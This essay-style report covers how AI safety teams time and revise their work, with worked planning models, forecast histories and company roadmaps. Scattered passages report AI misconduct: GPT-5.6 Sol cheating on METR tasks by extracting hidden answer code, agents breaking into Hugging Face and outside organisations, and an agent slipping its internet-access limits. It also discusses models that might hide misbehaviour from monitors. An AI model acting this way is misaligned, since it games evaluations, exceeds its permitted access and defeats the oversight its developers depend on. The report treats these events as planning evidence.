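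The milestones don't settle how much the company could get done in that time. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI makes AI research *a* times faster, safety research becomes

$$a^{0.6}$$

times faster. Larsen's 80% range for *a* at the start of the pause is 5 to 100, which gives 2.6 to 16 times for safety research. If the company spent nine months of a 12-month lead on its pause, it could fit in somewhere between two and twelve years of safety work at today's pace. If it had a one-month lead and paused for three weeks, it could fit in between two and eleven months. (The high ends are generous, because Greenblatt expects safety research to lag further behind as AI research gets very fast.)

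Greenblatt and Larsen warn that the roadmap is a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to something they are happy with. They also think misaligned AI might well take over even if a company followed it. In practice, they expect companies to act much less reasonably, pushing past the milestones without making a decision and handing over control by default when people can no longer keep up. Milestones therefore help only if someone is watching for them and has already decided what to do.

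### How much warning a milestone gives

A plan tied to milestones still depends on how long the work takes and how far apart the milestones are. Suppose a safeguard needs 18 months of work and has to be running when AI reaches a certain milestone. If milestones are 24 months apart, the team can start when AI reaches the previous one and finish with six months to spare. If they are eight months apart, a team that starts at the previous milestone will finish ten months late. Starting two milestones ahead gives it only 16 months, so it has to start three ahead.

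In general, the number of milestones ahead is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{L + d}{g} \right\rceil$$

where L is the time the work takes, g is the gap between milestones, and d is the time between AI reaching a milestone and the team finding out. The brackets mean rounding up. If it takes eight months to establish that AI has passed a milestone, the team needs 26 months in all. It then has to start two milestones ahead when the gap is 24 months, and four ahead when the gap is eight.

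The shorter gap is currently more realistic. If each milestone is a fourfold increase in task length, reaching the next one takes two doublings. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed task length doubling about every four months, so the gap would be about eight months. A 24-month gap would mean task length doubled only once a year.

The team could start three milestones ahead to be safe. But if progress then slowed and the gaps were 24 months after all, the team would finish the safeguard four and a half years before anyone needed it, and it might not fit the systems in use by then. So the team still has to forecast dates, because it needs to estimate how fast AI will move from one level to the next. That may be easier than estimating when AI will transform the world.

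Splitting the work would help. The team could spend the first ten months early on the parts least likely to go out of date, such as agreements with companies and the collection of examples. It could then start the last eight months of work when AI reaches the milestone just before the one that matters. If the milestones are eight months apart, the team would finish just in time, and if the gap is longer, it could design the final version around newer systems.

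Faster AI research would also speed up some of the preparation. Greenblatt estimates that safety research will go about three times faster, on average, between the end of the preparation phase and the arrival of AI that writes research code better than any person. If six of the safeguard's 18 months can't be shortened and the other 12 go three times faster, the safeguard would take ten months. That is still longer than the eight-month gap, so the team would still have to start two milestones ahead.

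The problem is worse for work that has no obvious use until AI is more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Governments face the same dilemma. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP examined their case and recommended some preparation now, although it found good evidence only of rapid progress towards full automation, and much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

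Milestones don't help with the slowest work. The team's new research field would take 15 years to build, so if milestones come eight months apart, the team would have to start 23 milestones before the field is needed. Nobody could name that many, so the team has to decide whether to found the field before AI progress gives any signal.

### Whether anyone can measure the milestones

METR's task lengths are an appealing milestone because they reduce AI's ability to a single number, but in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Estimating the number requires some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. He adds that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact.

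A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its task length depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
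|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Suppose the team had planned to start a new phase when AI reached 40 hours. The model was well short of that under METR's usual scoring rule but well past it with the cheating attempts excluded. If task length doubles every four months, going from 11.3 hours to 71 takes almost 11 months, and reaching 270 takes about 18. The choice of scoring rule alone could therefore change when the milestone is reached by as much time as the safeguard takes to build.

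METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other test results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. This is a reasonable way to judge a milestone, but a team that had planned to act on a number would have had to act on METR's opinion instead.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November results still describes AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure". This is partly because AI is improving unevenly. The best models can do about a week of software work, but they are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

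This unevenness affects the roadmap's milestones differently. AI could end the preparation phase mostly by being good at engineering, which is fairly easy to test. To reach the level at which the pause starts, it would also have to be good at safety research whose quality is hard to check. If AI is especially bad at such research, it could be speeding up the rest of AI research enormously by the time it reaches that level, which is why Larsen's range goes up to 100. A team that tracked only software tasks might think the pause was close when it was still far off.

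### Measuring the acceleration itself

The roadmap's threefold increase in research labour is closer to what planners care about than task length is. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, yet it found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. These statements fit together. If Claude simply took over 26% of the existing work and people spent all their time on the rest, the company would get through about 35% more. To triple its output this way, Claude would have to take over two-thirds of the work. (In reality, Claude also speeds up work that people lead and does some that nobody would otherwise have done, so the 26% can't be converted into an acceleration.)

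That same month, METR evaluated whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. A milestone plan depends mostly on the first question, but there is better evidence on the second. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and described the evaluation as preliminary.

In November, METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the company's own statement two months earlier, because the AI Futures Project attributes only a factor of 1.7 to AI itself.

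Whether that means the preparation phase is over depends on how much faster research gets when labour becomes more productive. Researchers also need computing power, so tripling their productivity won't triple the pace of progress. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that progress rises with the square root of research labour. Tripling labour would then make progress about 1.7 times faster, which matches the forecasters' estimate for Anthropic. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for the same share of it, the increase in labour could be from 1.5 to almost 6 times. So Anthropic may have reached the roadmap's first milestone in 2026 or may still be far from it.

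The alternative definition suggests it hasn't. An AI that could do virtually all of a senior engineer's job should do well on ordinary work, but none of the six models Hong tried met the standard for an employee. An organisation using the roadmap would have to decide which definition it trusted more, since Greenblatt and Larsen count meeting either one as enough.

METR has also tried measuring research ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent is better value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model the fastest, where a 1% cut in training time takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and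 some of the older models' apparent improvements were noise.

This kind of milestone is promising for a small team because a manager can use it to decide which experiments to give to agents. But it comes from a single contest, and METR calls its estimate of what people spend very uncertain. People spend most of their time on ideas that don't work, so the cost of a successful one is hard to establish.

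Outsiders have less evidence than this list of measurements suggests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary before publication, and METR's November report on the company's pace is heavily redacted. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the June post, although METR says this didn't change any conclusions. A safety team outside the companies often can't check how close a milestone is, and has to trust people who can't share all their evidence.

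Trustworthiness is harder to measure than ability, and the company has to judge it to know when to end its pause. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that nobody can rule this out by testing a model before release, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

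### When milestones come in a different order

A milestone plan also assumes that AI's abilities and their effects on society arrive in a known order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* considers several orders. In one, AI research accelerates quietly while the rest of the world stays much the same. Preparing to automate safety research would then be especially important, and people could leave most other preparations until they had superintelligent AI to help. In another, AI transforms the economy before anyone builds human-level AI, so the institutions that have to respond to human-level AI would already be very different from today's.

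For the team of ten, the order matters most if a step in its plan depends on something outside AI research. For example, it might plan to ask regulators for mandatory monitoring once AI agents are common in ordinary businesses. If research accelerates quietly inside a few companies, that signal might come after the monitoring was needed. The team could avoid this by writing down two signals for the step, such as widespread use of agents and a threefold increase in research labour, and acting on whichever comes first.

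An organisation should also write down what would count as reaching each milestone. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Without written criteria, people on the same team could disagree in this way just when they have to make a decision.

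### Acting on an unclear reading

Companies' safety thresholds are easier for outsiders to observe. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of its new models reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it within months. A team that had waited for OpenAI to announce this before starting work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build would now have nearly all of that work left, with the model already in use.

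A better approach is to act before the reading is clear, if the cost of a false alarm is low enough. Let C be the cost of starting too early and B the loss from starting too late. The team should start once the probability that AI has reached the milestone is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a false start wastes $100,000 of staff time and a late start loses $900,000 of value, the team should start once there is a 10% chance that the milestone has been reached. METR's usual scoring put GPT-5.6 Sol well short of the 40-hour milestone. But the 71-hour estimate implied at least a 50% chance that the model had passed 40 hours, so a team that gave even a one in five chance to that estimate being nearer the truth would have reached the 10% threshold. That team should have started in June, although nobody could tell whether the model had reached the milestone.

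The same rule gives a different answer for decisions that are hard to reverse. If the team stopped its five-year programme and gave all the research to AI agents because of a false alarm, it could lose the staff and the trust it had spent years building. It might reasonably want to be 80% sure before making that change, and could give the agents a few experiments in the meantime.

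## When to revise a plan

The team of ten can adopt a plan without settling every year of it. Manufacturers often use rolling planning, in which they make a long plan, carry out the first part, and then make a new long plan from where they are. The team might plan through 2036 but commit only to its work for 2027, then at the end of that year plan through 2037. Planning the later years is still useful because it shows what has to start now.

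### How far ahead the plan has to look

Wagner and Whitin (1958), in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, showed that a factory can sometimes settle its early production decisions without any data on later months. They studied a factory that makes one product. Every production run has a setup cost and unsold goods cost money to store, so the factory has to choose between many small runs and a few large ones. They also gave a method for finding the cheapest schedule.

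Suppose a factory pays $100 to set up a production run and $1 a month to store each unit. Customers want 40 units in the first month, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. Making 70 units in the first month costs $130, including storage, while separate runs in the first two months would cost $200. The factory will need another run in the third month anyway, because storing 120 units for even one month costs more than a new run. That run or a later one can supply everything customers want afterwards. The factory should therefore make 70 units now, whatever happens from the fourth month on.

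The factory's forecast horizon, the distance it has to look ahead to get today's decision right, is three months. Its decision horizon, the period whose decisions are then settled, is two. (*The development of planning horizon theory and the comparison of decision/forecast horizons* compares the two ideas for businesses that make finite plans but expect to run indefinitely.)

The forecast horizon would be longer if customers wanted only 20 units in the third month. The factory should then make 90 units now if they wanted 120 in the fourth month, but 70 if they wanted 35 in the fourth month and none after that.

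In a detailed numerical study, *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* found that these horizons usually cover only a few orders. *Forecast Horizons in the Discounted Dynamic Lot Size Model* proves a limit for the case where demand starts out constant. If the most economical order lasts m months, the factory never has to look further ahead than

$$m(m+1)$$

months, which is six months for an order that lasts two. Lundin and Morton (1975), in *Planning Horizons for the Dynamic Lot Size Model*, argue that a manager with incomplete information shouldn't fix a horizon in advance. It is better to solve the problem for longer and longer periods until a stopping rule shows that looking further is unnecessary.

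The example depends on the factory knowing demand for the first three months, paying the same to make a unit in any month, never delivering late, and being able to make any number of units at once. If it could make only 100 units a month, it would have to start on the third month's order early, and a huge order in the sixth month might affect what it makes today.

A safety team resembles the factory with limited capacity, because it can't do five years of research in the month when someone needs it. Nobody seems to have proved a similar theorem for research, but it is reasonable to infer that a team needs to look ahead only as far as later possibilities would change what it does now. If the team of ten has ruled out founding a field, it can choose between the monitoring tool and the five-year programme without deciding whether transformative AI is more likely to arrive in 2050 or 2070, since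 the programme would be finished long before either date. A team still considering founding a field has to look at least 15 years ahead.

The team could try something like Lundin and Morton's procedure, comparing the first year of plans of increasing length. A one-year plan might contain only the tool. A six-year plan might add hiring for the programme, which would have to begin this year. If a ten-year plan had the same first year as the six-year one, the team could probably stop extending the plan, though it would have no proof that the first year would stay the same in a longer one.

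### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts moved a lot in 2025 and 2026, and not always in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Both men's previous forecasts were about three months old.

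Some of this change came from new measurements. METR's results for recent models led both forecasters to think that task lengths were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what an automated coder would need. He had assumed it would have to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he lowered this to one-year tasks.

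The forecasting site Metaculus hosts the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The community's predicted date moved earlier between February and August 2025, but had moved later again by October.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | May 2027 |
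| August 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

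The forecasts are about different events, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The Metaculus question also requires someone to test the system and announce it publicly, which could delay the date even while AI improves. Its August 2028 estimate predates METR's November report on Anthropic and may have changed since. On Kokotajlo's central view, the automated coder should now arrive by the end of 2027, because an AI that could replace a company's researchers could presumably replace its programmers too.

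In the autumn, other people also moved their forecasts earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI that can fully improve itself is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). A test of how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results partly persuaded him. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt, although the test didn't cover choosing which problem to work on. Ord's median was still 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him in the summer, and his forecast was already wide enough to include most of the changes in other people's forecasts.

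A forecast can also change because the question has changed. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. They decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using the dates would have needed to check whether their version allowed for a slowdown.

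### What it would have cost to follow them

Suppose a team decided to work only on projects due before Kokotajlo's latest median forecast. In January 2026 it could have started a three-year project. In April it would have dropped that for a two-year project, and in November it would have dropped the second project for a tool that would take six months to build. By then, a team costing $3 million a year would have spent about $2.5 million on two projects it didn't finish. Some of the work would have been useful later, but probably much less than half if the projects had little in common.

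A team using the Metaculus date in the same way would have lost nothing. At the end of August 2025, the community estimated that weakly general AI was about 20 months away, so the team could have started an 18-month project. By late July 2026 the estimate had moved to 25 months away, and the team could have carried on. A team can finish its project when the estimated date moves later, but may be left with half a project if the date moves earlier. In either case, the original date may have led the team to choose the wrong project.

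The first team could also have ended up where it began. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when he and his colleagues started writing it. Kokotajlo's median then moved to a later date, and in November 2026 he was expecting 2027 again. A team that had changed projects each time would have had its work disrupted twice.

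A team that planned around the whole distribution would have had less reason to change its plan. In August 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from January 2026 to June 2030, which easily includes the new median. The same evidence can also matter to one project and not another. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. It gave a reasonable case for raising the chance by 2033, since the steady trend was easier to trust, but a stronger case for lowering it. This might affect a team deciding whether to rush out a tool, but would hardly affect one deciding whether to continue a five-year programme.

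Even the November forecast needn't change every decision, because the chance of arrival before 2028 doesn't affect the choice between two projects that are both due later. If the chances for all later years fell in proportion, a project due in January 2033 would still have to be worth 1.9 times as much as one due in January 2029. The change would favour only projects that finish by the end of 2027, such as the monitoring tool.

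A team should also apply a different test to a project it has already started. Suppose the programme is worth 1 if it finishes in time, and a shorter project is worth 0.6 and has a 70% chance of finishing in time. The shorter project then has an expected value of 0.42, so a team that hasn't started the programme should do so only if it has more than a 42% chance of finishing in time. But a team already two years into the programme might lose a company's trust by switching, or staff who don't want to change subject. If that loss is 0.05, the team should continue as long as its chance of finishing in time is above 37%. It also has only three years left, so on any given forecast it is more likely to finish in time than a new team. This isn't the sunk cost fallacy, because the calculation leaves out the money already spent.

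### Fixed reviews and triggers

The simplest way to keep a plan up to date is to review it at fixed intervals. A team that reviews its plan annually will consider news six months after it arrives, on average, and one that reviews quarterly will consider it after six weeks. If a review takes all ten people two days, four a year would take 3–4% of the team's time, which is acceptable. But at each review the team may also be tempted to change things for the sake of it.

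Reviews can also fall behind schedule. The AI Futures Project had tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but its second update of 2026, labelled "Q2.5", was delayed until mid-August because the group was busy finishing *AI 2040* and changing its model. A team with a research deadline may well struggle to keep to a quarterly schedule if a group whose main job is forecasting can't.

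A team shouldn't expect every review to make it more certain about when transformative AI will arrive. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast range, it replied that the range should narrow on average but could easily widen, especially if AI seemed further away, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

If a team agrees in advance on what will trigger a revision, it can respond to important news sooner. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a task length of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached roughly 12 hours and that her forecast now seemed much too low. A team that had built her January forecast into an annual plan would have relied on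 it for another ten months. But a trigger based only on that measurement would have been unreliable, because the 12-hour estimate was so rough.

The choice of trigger also affects when the team acts. Many people changed their forecasts after METR's report in November, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. A team that had agreed to hold a review once a developer or an outside evaluator reported a speed-up of 1.5 times would have met then, instead of waiting for METR. thezvi thinks people should have made much of the change to their forecasts months before, because the companies had been saying similar things all along. That is a little harsh on outsiders, who had good reason to want independent checks of companies' claims about their own products.

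A trigger in a written policy can still leave people unsure whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold. A team can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down a number, its source and the name of the person who decides.

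Triggers do not cover the case where AI fails to arrive, because no event sets them off. A team that keeps building short-term tools because AI always seems three years away therefore needs a set date to review whether it should have started a longer project. It could decide now, for example, that if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by January 2029, it will again consider founding the field.

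The team of ten could reasonably hold one full review a year and a short check every quarter, and set two or three triggers for a special review. For the programme, a trigger could be two independent forecasts that put its chance of finishing in time below 37%. The team should require two because a single forecaster's numbers can be unsteady. One forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave his position relative to Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected himself after checking his numbers more closely and remarked that his views clearly weren't very stable.

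Between reviews, the team could leave assignments alone unless a trigger is met. *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* similarly recommends that factories keep their schedule stable for an initial period, even if later forecasts change. For researchers, six months would be long enough to finish a useful piece of work. Ord also suggests that anyone who takes late arrival seriously spend less time following the daily news about AI and who is ahead.

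### The unplanned revisions of 2026

The biggest changes of plan in 2026 came from incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

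Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

If each of the 150 engineers needed a month to learn the new work, the move would have taken over 12 years of working time before everyone was fully productive. A large company can spare that time, and the move was probably worthwhile because these incidents exposed weak safeguards that would matter whether transformative AI arrived in 2027 or 2040. But moving people quickly doesn't make up for starting late on security measures that Hobbhahn warned may take years to develop.

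OpenAI paused for a second time less than a month after restarting its largest run. The two incidents were different, so the first pause may have fixed the problem that prompted it. Still, an organisation that writes down when it will stop should also write down what has to be true before it restarts. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision to people under pressure to resume.

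Small teams outside the companies can prepare for such moments by leaving some time unassigned. If the team of ten reserved a tenth of its working time, it could put four people on an urgent problem for three months each year. After the Hugging Face attack, the team could have adapted the monitoring tool to look for agents communicating with each other, without taking anyone off the programme.

### Naming a year in public

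An organisation that publishes its plans can also lose credibility when it has to revise them. Forecasters may intend a named year as the median estimate for an event, but Ord thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that it hasn't happened. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss the people who named it, and perhaps everyone else working on AI safety. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*.

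This loss would matter most if AI arrived late. Ord worries that people working on catastrophic risks could lose much of their influence by 2035 if the changes they warned about still haven't come. He advises them to be less willing to say things now that would make their position look discredited in that case.

The November forecast makes the problem harder to avoid, because its title names 2027 again. Lifland and colleagues give only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so the year could pass without it even if their odds are right. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while urging companies and governments to do so. If companies and governments followed this advice, such AI might not arrive by the end of 2027 for that reason, and critics could easily count the forecast as a second failed prediction.

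Keeping quiet to protect a reputation would be worse if the danger is real, since governments can't prepare for a risk that nobody tells them about. thezvi proposes a test that a plan fails if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback when the crucial events take longer. No five-year project could pass the first half, so the test suits the whole field's plan better than one team's. An organisation that wants people to prepare for 2027 could explain in the same announcement what it will be doing in 2032 if transformative AI still hasn't arrived.

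## What horizons safety organisations have chosen

Organisations often change what they work on long before they publish a new strategy, and some announce a long-term goal and drop it within months. Their published plans therefore have to be compared with what they did next, although most of the evidence comes from their own reports.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI chose an unusually clear medium horizon in July 2023, when it gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company believed superintelligence could arrive that decade. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI was very unsure how fast AI would develop over the next few years, so it chose to prepare for superintelligence rather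 than the easier case of AI about as capable as people.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and hand research over to it, using large amounts of computing power to scale up the work. This required a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would then search the trained model for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

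OpenAI would count the problem as solved only once the evidence had convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. If convincing them took one of the four years, the team would have three left for the research.

OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. Because the amount was fixed, it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If that computing power had doubled every year, the entire amount promised would have equalled just over 1% of what the company had by mid-2027.

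Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised allocation. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left the company. The team lasted about ten of its planned 48 months, which is poor evidence on whether four years would have been enough. It shows that a medium-horizon project can fail years before its deadline for reasons unrelated to when AI arrives.

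Some of the agenda continued after the team ended. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI, but listed Leike as the head of a safety team at Anthropic. Researchers at Anthropic have since used AI agents to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is close to the first step of the 2023 plan.

### The target for March 2028

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two new targets, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an AI researcher that could handle entire projects in 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The second target, now March 2028, was about 29 months away at the time, which makes this a short-horizon plan.

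The Superalignment team had wanted an automated researcher for alignment. OpenAI now hopes to have one for AI research in general by March 2028, and one reason it gives is that such a system could also do safety research. OpenAI acknowledges in its September 2026 report that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. The report sets no date for any safety result, so a safety team preparing for March 2028 can't tell from it when OpenAI expects to know how to make the researcher safe.

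OpenAI reported in September that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. Its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. So the company could be on schedule with most of the harder work still to do.

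The report also gives evidence of how researchers respond when a company restricts its most advanced work. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models on 7 August, the computing power used by the training experiments it analysed on models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so by the same figures the total used by all the analysed experiments fell by only about 2%. For slower safety research to gain from such a restriction, someone would have to reserve the computing power for it beforehand, or other projects would take it.

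### Google DeepMind's move towards production

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan doesn't depend on a single date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers AI that is at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and finds it plausible that such AI will exist by 2030. The paper also cites large changes in forecasts, including Cotra's median for transformative AI, which moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years, and the combined forecast from surveys of AI researchers, which moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. It concludes that nobody should put much weight on any particular future.

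The paper plans over a shorter period than its forecast covers. It considers evidence for the next five years, partly because planning much further ahead is difficult in such a fast-moving field. To keep its approach "anytime", it focuses on methods that fit today's systems and leaves out foundational research that could take many years, though it accepts that this research might eventually do more for safety.

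This choice could go wrong in two ways. If AI progress slowed drastically, much of the work would matter less, but the danger it was meant to prevent would also be smaller. If a different kind of AI replaced today's, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to rethink its approach. The second case is worse, and it becomes more likely the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. The plan is therefore weakest in the late scenarios that Ord thinks people neglect.

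By July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team had moved closer to the company's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team is "now fully in the midgame". It used to favour conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence. It avoided the everyday priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now has a group, Deep Alignment, that works with the Gemini developers to get safety improvements into the model.

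Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. First, today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research that the same safety methods will work on both. Second, choices that developers make now may affect later systems. Third, the team wants to be prepared if timelines are short and the next few Gemini models start doing AI research. Only the third reason depends on early arrival, so someone who expected transformative AI in 2038 could also support the change.

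Another large change had little to do with timelines. The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. They moved most of their effort elsewhere after getting mostly negative results on a range of practical tasks. An outsider who saw only the shift from a fundamental technique to more practical work might have wrongly attributed it to short timelines.

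Monitoring is a rare case in which the delay between starting safety research and using it can be measured. About two years before the summary, the team made experiments on monitoring a priority because companies might soon need it in practice. Many researchers then thought that an AI system's written reasoning was too unreliable to be useful. The team argued that a model has to reason in writing to solve a difficult problem, so the writing should contain useful information, and then tested this. It has since worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into agents that the company uses internally, and with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to study the practical problems.

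Going from a research priority to a system in use therefore took roughly two years, at a company that could install the result itself. The team of ten hopes to build its monitoring tool in six months. It can skip much of the research but would also have to persuade a company to install the tool, so six months looks optimistic. Google DeepMind's experience with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, is another reason to doubt that estimate. Adding them to Gemini meant changing many parts of Google's systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the company's safety framework with getting such work started well before anyone needed it.

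Google DeepMind also does slower research than the 2025 paper suggests. One group studies debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's arguments so that a less capable judge can find the mistakes. Another works on a theory of agency. It has proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. The group hopes to develop these results into a broader theory of how to infer what an AI system believes and wants. Shah and Farquhar don't give a date for either project, which makes sense when each step depends on the last.

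They also describe a gap that matters to the team of ten. A test that could catch a model hiding its real aims would be hugely important but seems very hard to build, so Google DeepMind has mostly developed simpler tests that might catch early, less competent schemers. The five-year programme on what goals a trained system has would address this gap directly, which makes it more valuable if it succeeds. But a well-resourced team has found the same problem close to intractable, which should lower the estimate of the programme's chance of success.

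### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (version history in Anthropic, 2023). The roadmap is a public list of goals, most with deadlines. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that once Anthropic's models reach the policy's threshold for automated research, the company must pursue the relevant goals whatever its competitors do.

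Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. It has set goals with public deadlines, and expects to have met most of the goals by then. It publishes the deadlines because it thinks they help different departments work together, which many of the goals require.

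| Goal | Deadline | Reported by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this |
| Keeping training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
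| Better internal testing of safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Fully automated investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Central records of AI development, with AI checking them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, and extended to data centres and platforms |

The goal that Anthropic met early shows how AI can shorten a project. The company normally pays outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same work and compared the system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had not yet published the full details.

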